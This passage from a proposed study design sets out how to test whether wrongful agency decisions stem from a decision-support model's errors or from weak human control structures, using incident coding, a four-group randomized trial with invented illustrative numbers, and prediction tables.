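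Analysts agree least about links, so coders should not draw them freely. For each possible link, they would answer fixed questions, such as whether the decision quotes the model's output and whether colleagues without the model decided similar cases differently. The researchers would test this method in a pilot with 30 other deployments. If kappa for any part of the cascade claim stayed below 0.6, they would rewrite the questions and try again with new cases. During the main study, coders would also repeat a tenth of their cases after a month to check whether their answers were consistent.

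Coding the incidents cannot show on its own whether wrongful decisions depend on the model's errors, so the study also needs the four-group trial proposed earlier, with offices assigned at random and a better model that makes half as many errors. The table shows invented numbers of wrongful decisions for groups of equal size. In an unchanged group, all 200 wrongful decisions depend on the model's errors if the cascade account is right, but only 40 do if the control account is right. In both cases, staff who see appeal results make half as many wrongful decisions as they otherwise would.

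| Group | If the cascade is right | If the control account is right |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 200 |
| Better model | 100 | 180 |
| Appeal results | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 90 |

Both accounts predict 100 wrongful decisions in the group that receives only appeal results. A fall to that number would be a good reason to send out appeal results, but it would not show which account is right, because more careful checking also weakens a cascade. Introducing the better model would distinguish the accounts. Researchers could learn more from the appeal group by separately counting wrongful decisions that followed a correct output, since a strict cascade predicts there will be none.

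The predictions might look like this:

| Measure | Favours the cascade | Favours the control account | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful deployments that meet all four parts of the cascade claim | At least 50% | Under 25% | 25% to 50% |
| Harmful deployments with no malfunction | Under 16% | Over 29% | 16% to 29% |
| Score that better identifies harmful deployments in advance | The model's error rate | Weaknesses in the control structure | Neither is clearly better |
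| Wrongful decisions after the model's errors fall by half | Fall by at least 40% and stay down | Fall by less than 15%, or soon return | Anything else |

The limits for harm without a malfunction follow from the probabilities used earlier, 0.4 and 0.1. Under these, the evidence switches from favoring one account to favoring the other when about 23% of cases have no malfunction. Sampling error with 150 cases is about 7 percentage points either way, which gives the undecided range. The measure should also count as undecided if so many models lack a specification that the result could fall in two different columns.

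For the third measure, researchers would use half of the deployments to decide how much weight to give each score, then test those weights on the other half. A fair test is to take pairs of deployments, one harmful and one not, and count how often each score identifies the harmful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the model's error rate alone identifies the harmful deployment in 75% of pairs and adding the control score raises this only to 76%, the control account contributes little for the extra work of applying it.

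Results in the middle of the last row would still be useful. Halving the model's errors removes half of the harm that depends on them, so doubling the fall estimates that harm in full. A lasting 30% fall in wrongful decisions would mean that about 60% of them had depended on the model. This would not settle which account is better, but an agency would know roughly how much it could gain from buying a better model before it had to change anything else.
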